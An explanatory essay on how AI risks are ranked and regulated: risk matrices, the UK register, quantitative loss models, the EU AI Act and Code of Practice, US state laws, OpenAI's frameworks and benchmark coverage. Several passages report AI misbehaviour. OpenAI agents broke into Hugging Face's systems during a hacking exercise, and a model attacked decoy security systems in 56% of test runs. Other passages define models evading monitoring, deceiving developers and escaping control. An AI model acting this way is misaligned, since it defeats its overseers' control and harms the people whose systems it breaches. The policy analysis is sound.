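Another rule ranks risks by the worst harm they could cause and ignores how likely they are. In the example, that puts the concentration of power first, with a loss of 1,000 over 50 years, and the cyberattack second, with 100. The rule suits people who think nobody can estimate the chances, or who believe some outcomes are unacceptable at any probability.

It is hard to decide which worst case to use. Someone can always describe a worse cyberattack, perhaps one that destroys every bank record in the world, and the ranking would then depend on what people can imagine. People who use this rule therefore need to set a minimum likelihood, which can decide the order. If they exclude anything with a yearly chance below 3%, the concentration of power drops off the list and the cyberattack ranks first.

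### The case against coloured matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The colour of each square shows the priority of the risks in it, usually from green for low to red for high. Organizations use matrices for subjects such as terrorism, road building and climate change. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

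A grid can combine two criteria into one order. Each criterion is scored from zero to one. A risk is high if both scores are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.2 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.11 |
| Risk B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |

Risk A gets the higher rating although its expected loss is smaller, and the same reversal affects other risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as they do for both risks here. Among risks with that total, those rated low have both figures between 0.25 and 0.5, so their products are all above 0.125, while those rated medium have products below 0.125. Anyone who relied on the grid to choose between a medium risk and a low one from this group would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

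The matrix is least reliable for comparing risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. This pattern is common among AI risks, and these are the risks people most want to compare. For example, data leaks are frequent and mostly mild, while engineered pandemics are rare and terrible.

A matrix also hides differences between risks in the same square. In this grid, a risk that scores 0.55 on both scales and one that scores the maximum on both are both rated high, although the second has more than three times the expected loss.

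### When a matrix works

The same grid always separates high risks from low ones, because every high risk has a product above 0.25 and every low risk has a product below it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem about when a matrix agrees with the underlying quantities. One condition is that a red square must not share an edge with a green one, because otherwise two almost identical risks on either side of that edge would get opposite ratings.

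A matrix that meets Cox's conditions can separate clearly large risks from clearly small ones. Users should treat risks in the colour between them as undecided and go back to the original estimates. They also need numerical limits for each band, since "likely" can mean 30% to one person and 80% to another.

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends risk matrices because they prompt useful discussion, make priorities somewhat more consistent and keep workshops focused. Talbot thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating, but that a matrix can mislead when its users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In another essay, Talbot argues that critics test poorly defined matrices without the information that real users put into them.

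This is a good defence of using a matrix to run a meeting, but it doesn't show that the resulting order is right. Well-informed people who put Risk A and Risk B in the correct squares would still rank them in the wrong order. A team could use a matrix to guide the discussion, then rank the risks using the estimates from that discussion.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government uses a matrix for the whole country. Its *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks the UK faces. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, the July edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

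The five likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%, so each limit is five times the one before. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic. For each risk, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Excluding those extremes is one way to set the limit that a worst-case rule needs.

The impact score is based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security. A risk that would be catastrophic in one area could therefore score as high as one that would be catastrophic in several. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a disaster confined to one area, but it makes the score a poor measure of total harm.

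Time periods also affect the chart. Officials assess malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much faster. If an attack and a flood each have a 2% chance every year, the attack has about a 4% chance over two years and the flood has about a 10% chance over five. The flood goes one band higher although both are equally likely each year.

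In the 2026 edition, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the square for catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%, so the chart doesn't rank one above the other. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, describes them as the most severe risks Britain currently faces. A nationwide power cut would also be catastrophic, but officials think it much less likely.

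The UK government sorts risks into acute ones, which are events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, with separate entries for AI, cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

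The government says chronic risks need a different method because they are widespread and continuous. It would make little sense to estimate the chance that AI will start to affect the job market within five years, because it already does. AI still influences the acute risks indirectly. According to the guide, it can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Officials responsible for each risk must also show how chronic risks could make that risk worse.

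But some AI risks would be sudden. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The chronic label fits a slow loss of human influence better than it fits an AI system that escapes its developer and shuts down a power grid over a weekend. Classifying each scenario separately, instead of AI as a whole, would let officials plot the sudden ones next to pandemics and floods.

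### Replacing scores with quantities

Some researchers now try to estimate losses directly. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly loss for each one as follows:

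expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

They estimate this first without AI and then with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula, which subtracts the loss without AI from the loss with it and sums the differences across all routes to harm. Because the factors are multiplied, small improvements for attackers can greatly increase the harm. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

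One of SaferAI's models covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware providers and assume that 200 are groups of about that size. They estimate that 40% of those groups attack small and medium-sized companies, that 40% of those both steal and lock files, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

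They estimate that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. The figure of 200 is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from how often a group needs a success to stay motivated. Ten groups would therefore make about 2,000 attempts a year, of which 200 would succeed technically under their rough assumption of a 10% success rate.

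Many of these numbers are guesses, but readers can challenge them one at a time. Someone who thinks that 80% of the groups both steal and lock files can raise the estimate from ten groups to twenty and see how the result changes. A severity score of four out of five has no separate estimates that readers could adjust in this way.

Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on this risk model by considering what attackers could do with AI systems that had solved particular hacking tests. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account, reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight risk models, the team had a language model answer as five kinds of expert. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing.

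The two decreases, for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, may partly be artefacts. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very large losses from the average. In the cases they could compare, human experts estimated much larger increases than the language model did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

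### Two estimates in dollars

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a clearer dollar estimate. It covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. It estimates that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Its scenario assumes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the rare, powerful exploits that such worms need, and that anyone can download the AI model without safeguards.

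In that scenario, their model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. They also asked security experts and skilled forecasters about the total damage from all worm attacks in 2026, and the median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so Halstead and Righetti treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now look conservative.

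GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar calculation for the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. If AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

On these figures, bioterrorism ranks above worms by a factor of 10 to 100. But that depends on valuing a death at about $8 million. At $100,000 per death, the rate implied by the expert panel's severity scale, the 12,000 deaths would count as $1.2 billion, which is within the range for worms. The comparison also leaves out how likely AI is to reach each level of ability, so it doesn't rank the risks as they stand today.

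### Are detailed models better than direct estimates?

One reader commenting on SaferAI's account argued that experts might do better if asked directly for the total damage. Multiplying separate factors leaves out how people respond. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same.

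SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. It acknowledged that errors in combining the answers might cancel out this advantage, and said it hadn't yet compared the two methods or checked its models against real incidents. Using both methods, as Halstead and Righetti did, seems the best option for now. If the totals differ widely, the modellers know that they or the experts have missed something.

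A risk estimate can help people find neglected risks before anyone should trust its totals, as happened in nuclear safety. In 1975, US regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators withdrew some of their support in 1979. But according to the estimate, apparently minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures that regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults the same year.

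### Checks on a combined ranking

A publisher that uses weights should change each one by a plausible amount and report whether the top risk changes. One that ranks risks by multiplication can report the values at which two risks would swap places. In the four-risk table, the concentration of power has a larger expected loss than the cyberattack if its yearly chance is above 0.5%, with the other inputs unchanged, or if it lasts more than 12.5 years at the original 2% chance. Readers can then judge whether those limits are plausible instead of arguing about the exact inputs.

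The range of estimates for a risk matters as much as the average. Suppose the yearly chance of the cyberattack is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 10%, so its expected loss is 2, 5 or 10. The chance of the concentration of power is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.4% or 2%, which gives 1, 4 or 20. On average, the concentration of power is worse, at 8.3 compared with 5.7, but only because of its 2% estimate. It is worse in only four of the nine possible combinations.

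With more inputs, a computer can draw a random value for each one from its range, rank the risks, and repeat this thousands of times. The publisher can then report how often each risk came first. It should decide in advance how often one risk must beat another to rank above it, perhaps in 90% of the draws, and give the same rank to risks that fall short. The concentration of power and the cyberattack would then share first place, and a funder choosing between them could compare what the money would achieve. That would probably be a tie too, since the original table shows 0.5 units removed for the cyberattack and 0.4 for the concentration of power.

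## Attaching legal duties to ranked risks

A funder can accept a tie between two risks and pay for work on both, but a law has to separate its ranks more clearly because they determine each company's duties. One company may have to withdraw a product, another may have to test its product before selling it, and a third may have no duties. Companies need to know in advance which duties apply to them, and a judge has to be able to settle any disagreement with the regulator.

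Most of the measures used to rank risks aren't suitable for setting legal duties. No court could decide whether a risk has a mean severity of 3.49 or 3.44. Lawmakers therefore use stand-ins that people can check, such as what a system is for, how much computing power went into training a model, or whether more than 50 people died in one incident. These stand-ins match the danger only roughly, and they can become less accurate as the technology changes.

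### The EU AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to the ISO definition. But legislators sorted whole classes of use into tiers, so a company looks up where its product falls without anyone calculating that product's risk. The table draws on the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
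|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, apps that make fake nude images of real people | Ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers; safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Checks before sale, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images, audio, video and text | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or marking the output |
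| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | No special duties |

This makes the law easier to apply but less exact. A tool that sorts job applications for a company hiring three people a year falls in the same tier as one for a company hiring 30,000, although the second could do far more damage.

The tiers rank uses of AI, so one technology can appear in several of them. Employers generally may not use AI to read their staff's emotions. In most other settings, the same software counts as high-risk. The transparency rules also cover it there, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary.

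The hospital's AI agent's tier also depends on what the agent does. If it only answers messages, it is probably a third-tier chatbot, and patients must be able to tell that they are writing to a machine. That duty would not have prevented the leak of 4,000 records, although data protection law would still apply. The agent would be high-risk if the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

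### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates below come from the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
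| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of output by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

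The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026 but have been postponed, so *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses, describes transparency as the main new compliance task for that month. For now, the third tier carries more duties than the second. A chatbot that suggests recipes must already disclose that it is a machine, while a system that decides who gets a loan has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

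The delay came from late technical standards and had little to do with the size of the risks. Companies can most easily show they comply with the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU has formally recognized. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament briefing reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. If a legislature puts a use in a high tier before anyone has agreed how to check it, it may have to postpone the duties.

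The transition rules also exempt any high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it outside the high-risk rules for as long as nobody redesigns it. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, which is August 2030.

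### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. According to the copy of *Article 7* published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a new use must belong to an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

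The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it judges the second condition, lettered (a) to (k):

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The system and its use | (a) intended purpose; (b) how widely people use it or are likely to; (c) the data it processes, especially sensitive data; (d) how autonomous it is and whether a person can override it |
| Evidence of harm | (e) harm so far, or significant concerns about likely harm |
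| Severity | (f) how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group |
| The people affected | (g) whether they can avoid the system's decision; (h) whether they are vulnerable or have little power against the organization using it |
| Permanence | (i) how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome |
| Reasons against listing | (j) the system's benefits; (k) how well existing EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress |

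The list includes most of what the earlier steps covered. Criterion (k) resembles neglectedness, since a risk that other laws already control has a weaker case for inclusion. But the criteria have no weights and no pass mark. This avoids the arithmetical errors of a scoring system, though it also makes the Commission's decisions hard to predict.

The article doesn't specify which existing use a new one should match. Suppose the uses on the list range in risk from three to nine on some scale. A new use at four is riskier than the lowest entry but less risky than most of the others. If the Commission compares new uses with the lowest entry, that one entry can justify adding many more.

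Criterion (i), on reversibility, doesn't help the Commission put lasting harms ahead of brief ones. The Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights, and a use can't meet the second condition unless it threatens one of those three. Nearly every serious candidate therefore gets the same answer. Someone who loses a flat because of a wrong credit score and someone who waits two days for a corrected exam mark could both have suffered a harm that isn't easily reversible. The rule does stop companies from arguing that an appeals process makes a dangerous system harmless.

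The requirement to stay within existing areas is a bigger limit. If AI companions turned out to cause serious psychological harm, and no listed area covered them, the Commission couldn't add them however high the risk was. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would have to change the law. They can also block any addition by objecting within three months. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

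### Systemic risks under the EU's Code of Practice

The four tiers don't suit a general-purpose model, which has no single use. The Act therefore ranks these models by capability and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, who must assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models). It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

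The law leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in another way. CSET (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral supported the Code and that Meta had refused to sign. CSET also wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume a signatory complies with the Act. The European Parliament briefing contradicts this, since only harmonised standards have that effect. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

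The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. A signatory starts by listing possible risks of five types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The examples range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and harm to animals. The signatory then considers whether each risk is systemic. Three characteristics are essential:

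- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models
- it has a significant impact on the EU market
- that impact can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model

Six more count in favour of calling a risk systemic:

- it grows with a model's capabilities
- it grows with the number of people the model reaches
- it can arrive faster than people can respond
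- it can set off other risks
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

These six considerations are looser than OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" condition. Speed and permanence are only two of them, so a slow and reversible harm could still qualify. The essential characteristics exclude more risks. Discrimination in hiring is a risk to fundamental rights, but much simpler software can also discriminate, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. It would then fall outside the process because of its source, even if it was very large.

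Four risks don't have to pass this test, because every signatory must assess them for every model that the Code covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers

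For each systemic risk, a signatory must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. It normally judges acceptability by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit a risk the signatory identified itself, it may use other criteria, but the Code doesn't offer that choice for the four named risks.

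The order within the list of four has no legal effect. Whether a risk is on the list matters much more, because a company can consider an unlisted risk such as concentration of power, decide that it isn't systemic for its model, and go no further. For every risk, listed or not, the company decides how much it will accept. CSET points out that the company must at least set these limits in advance, so it can't quietly change them when a release is due.

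The computing threshold is a proxy that becomes less accurate over time. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, or let developers quickly contest the presumption.

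### The objection that the evidence is thin

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) criticized the first draft of the list, which had six entries. The company argued that CBRN weapons were a remote concern and called loss of control a "speculative notion" without a clear threat model. It thought persuasion depended too much on context to be tested usefully in the model alone. It also complained that the categories came from the safety policies of a few large developers, which could afford to meet requirements about remote risks more easily than small developers could.

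Hugging Face hosts models from many small developers, so it had an interest in a lighter code, but its criticism of the list's origins is fair. Company policies had helped define what counted as a serious risk, and the Code then turned much of that definition into a compliance standard. The drafters did change the list, and the final version no longer names large-scale discrimination and includes automated AI research under loss of control.

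The usual reply is that waiting for proof also carries risk. An analysis for the California Legislature answers a similar objection by citing a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report: early measures may prove unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late to prevent the harm. In the Code's preamble, signatories likewise accept the precautionary principle, particularly where the data don't yet allow a full assessment, and agree to take current trends into account.

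Precaution is easier to justify for listing a risk than for imposing a ban, because listing mainly obliges companies to study the risk. Suppose tests for one risk cost signatories a total of €5 million a year, and there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, in which case the tests would prevent €1 billion in losses. The expected benefit is €10 million, twice the cost. But if nobody has a test that works, the expected benefit is close to zero, however likely the danger is. The lack of any method for assessing a risk is therefore a stronger reason to leave it off the list than thin evidence that it exists.

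Much of the objection no longer holds for three of the four risks. OpenAI's leading models now count as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and the break-in at Hugging Face is at least one concrete case of loss of control. The argument about persuasion has held up better, as has Hugging Face's concern about failures from careless deployment, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code. The final Code lists major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure only as examples for companies to consider.

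### American and Chinese triggers

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, ranks developers as well as risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet the threshold for deaths or monetary damage and involve one of the three kinds of model behaviour described earlier, which don't include manipulation.

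The text in AGORA sets a separate threshold for reporting "critical safety incidents", which can be much lower. A loss of control that injures one person counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger.

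The law's casualty threshold was a drafting choice. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The final version lowered it to more than 50. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. This yearly review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it addresses who has the duties but not which dangers trigger them. The EU's Article 7, by contrast, lets officials add to the list of uses.

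New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. An amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The text from the New York State Senate replaces the entire earlier article, and its new statement of intent closely follows California's wording. Unlike California, New York gives its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, so the two states' triggers may not stay the same.

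Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, but it has three serious proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, because developers would need approval before each one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

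These bills would attach much heavier consequences to a ranking than the state laws do. A regulator that wrongly decides a model is dangerous could keep it off the market, whereas a company that wrongly decides a risk isn't catastrophic under SB 53 may publish an incomplete report. Most of the lawsuits would therefore be over the definition of "dangerous". Hashim and colleagues also note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the July version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with duties that depended on the developer's size.

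China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 as guidance rather than law, grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Regulators can observe all three factors without estimating the probability of a disaster. The setting and scale of use closely match factors in Article 7, while the level of intelligence is nearer to the EU's test for general-purpose models. Using all three lets one scheme cover both ordinary applications and frontier models, which the EU handles under separate rules. But the factors describe exposure more than harm. Two equally capable systems with a million users each in the same industry could get the same grade even if one made permanent mistakes and the other's were easy to correct.

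### OpenAI's framework as a test case

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how legal duties can bring back a risk that a company had dropped from its own list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it didn't fit the company's criteria. Three months later, the EU published its Code, which names four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI issued the new framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and it included manipulation again. The table compares how the two OpenAI documents treat each named risk.

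| Risk named in the Code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in a research category | Three tiers, with the upper two describing only biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; replication, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in research categories | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for self-improvement |
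| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Named, with no tiers |

Manipulation almost certainly returned because of the law. OpenAI hadn't put it back in the Preparedness Framework, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it, so of the two regimes, only the Code required it. The list also seems to have changed how OpenAI treats loss of control. Under the company's own framework, a model's ability to evade its monitors was a research topic with no thresholds. In the new framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it works at roughly the level of a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning.

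A legal list can therefore override a company's entry test. It also changes who has to justify an omission. In 2025 OpenAI could remove persuasion from its list of risks by changing its policy and publishing its reasons. As a participant in the Code, it now has to report to a regulator on persuasion, and outsiders can compare its public summary with the Code's text.

The Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks, but OpenAI gives none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says the risk may be easier to manage by monitoring how people use a model after release. OpenAI also defines the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its definition mentions distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code mentions high-stakes decision-makers as targets, so a model that gradually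 misled one finance minister would fit the Code's definition more clearly than OpenAI's.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken its commitments. The framework is only the public summary of a longer document, and the version OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain tiers. The nuclear gap in the table may have a similar explanation, although OpenAI also repeats its earlier point about classified information.

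The law has made OpenAI name manipulation as a risk, but it can't supply a method for measuring it. If the full version has no tiers for manipulation either, the duty has little force before release, because OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable partly by checking which tier a model has reached. Without tiers, no test result can be too high, and a very persuasive model could pass through the process with OpenAI describing its persuasiveness but never judging whether it is acceptable.

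OpenAI's preference for monitoring resembles Hugging Face's 2024 argument, although the two companies had different interests in the Code. Their agreement makes the difficulty more credible, but their position is also convenient for both, since monitoring after release doesn't delay their products. Monitoring would also miss some of the harm, because people who have been successfully manipulated have no reason to complain.

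The AI Office could test how hard the problem is by asking for one provisional tier. For example, a model might reach that tier if ten-minute conversations with it changed volunteers' opinions on an unfamiliar policy question twice as often as conversations with a professional campaigner. Researchers could run that experiment in a few weeks. It wouldn't show whether the model could swing an election, but it would give OpenAI and the regulator a number to compare across models, and the tier would set a point at which the company had to explain why it was going ahead.

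## Checking whether testing, rules and public attention follow the ranking

OpenAI added manipulation to its legal framework after the EU's Code named it, and the law is by far the best explanation for the timing. Few claims about a ranking's influence are this well supported. Companies often test for the risk at the top of a list, but they might have done so without the list.

Suppose a security body ranks data leaks first in January, and by December 60% of companies test for leaks. If 58% already did so in January, the ranking changed very little. If only 20% did, the ranking may have caused the rise, but so may a famous leak in March. Companies can also influence rankings, as when their policies shaped the EU's list. The best evidence would be a comparison between companies that used the ranking and similar ones that didn't. A dated decision citing the ranking as the reason is weaker evidence,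 but much easier to find.

### What public benchmarks test

Developers compare their models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If testing followed the EU Code, benchmarks would contain many questions about the four risks it names. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for such questions in six benchmarks, five of which appear in the big developers' reports.

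The team started with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies, such as making things up) that the Code tells developers to consider. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the team used the language model whose labels agreed best with theirs to label all 194,955 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. The team then judged which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four risks, and added up the questions. The last column of the table covers only the questions closest to each risk.

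| Risk named in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

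The 88.2% figure overstates how thoroughly manipulation is tested, because nearly all of those questions are about false statements or social bias. A model can get a historical date wrong, for example, without manipulating anyone. Only 0.3% of the questions test the ability to manipulate. The total may also count some questions more than once, because one question can have several labels.

The loss-of-control figure is inflated too. Of the 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still sabotage its developer's work.

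So these benchmarks barely test any of the four risks. This is weaker evidence about what developers test, because the six benchmarks leave out companies' private tests and SecureBio, a set of biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, according to the study's survey of developers. Counting questions is also a poor measure of effort. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, supplies 59% of the questions. If a developer spent half its testing budget on 40 difficult hacking challenges, those challenges would add only 0.02% to the total.

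All six benchmarks are also older than the final Code, so the study can't show whether developers responded to it. The study is more useful as a baseline. If someone repeated the count in 2027 and included the tests developers had added since, a rise in questions about evading oversight could at least be a response to the Code.

### Tests that came from lists, and one that came from an incident

Some tests come directly from lists of risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its categories from eight government frameworks, from the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. It sorts them into 314 specific risks within 45 broader groups. A risk that no government or company had written down would not have been included. Being on a list can therefore get a risk tested, but this isn't evidence that a higher rank gets it tested more, or that any developer changed a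 model because of the results.

An accident, like a list of top risks, can influence what gets tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking exercise. The test gives a model very hard or impossible tasks and places decoys nearby, to see whether it will attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had already tracked cybersecurity for years, but it says the incident informed this test.

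### Use of OWASP's categories

Others have adopted OWASP's vocabulary. The open-source program garak, which attacks language models to find weaknesses, labels many of its attacks with OWASP's codes so engineers can group the results by risk. Shifat and colleagues used the 2025 list to classify security notices. But a scanner that runs every attack treats the tenth risk the same as the first, so the ranking doesn't affect how it works.

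Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the August 2026 edition, so researchers can test whether the order matters. Suppose security teams that use the list averaged 40 hours a year checking agents' permissions before the change and 70 after it. Suppose also that the average for teams that don't use the list rose from 40 hours to 55, perhaps because they had more agents to check. The new order could then account for about 15 of the 30 extra hours, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could make the same comparison using audit reports or the security requirements in buyers' contracts.

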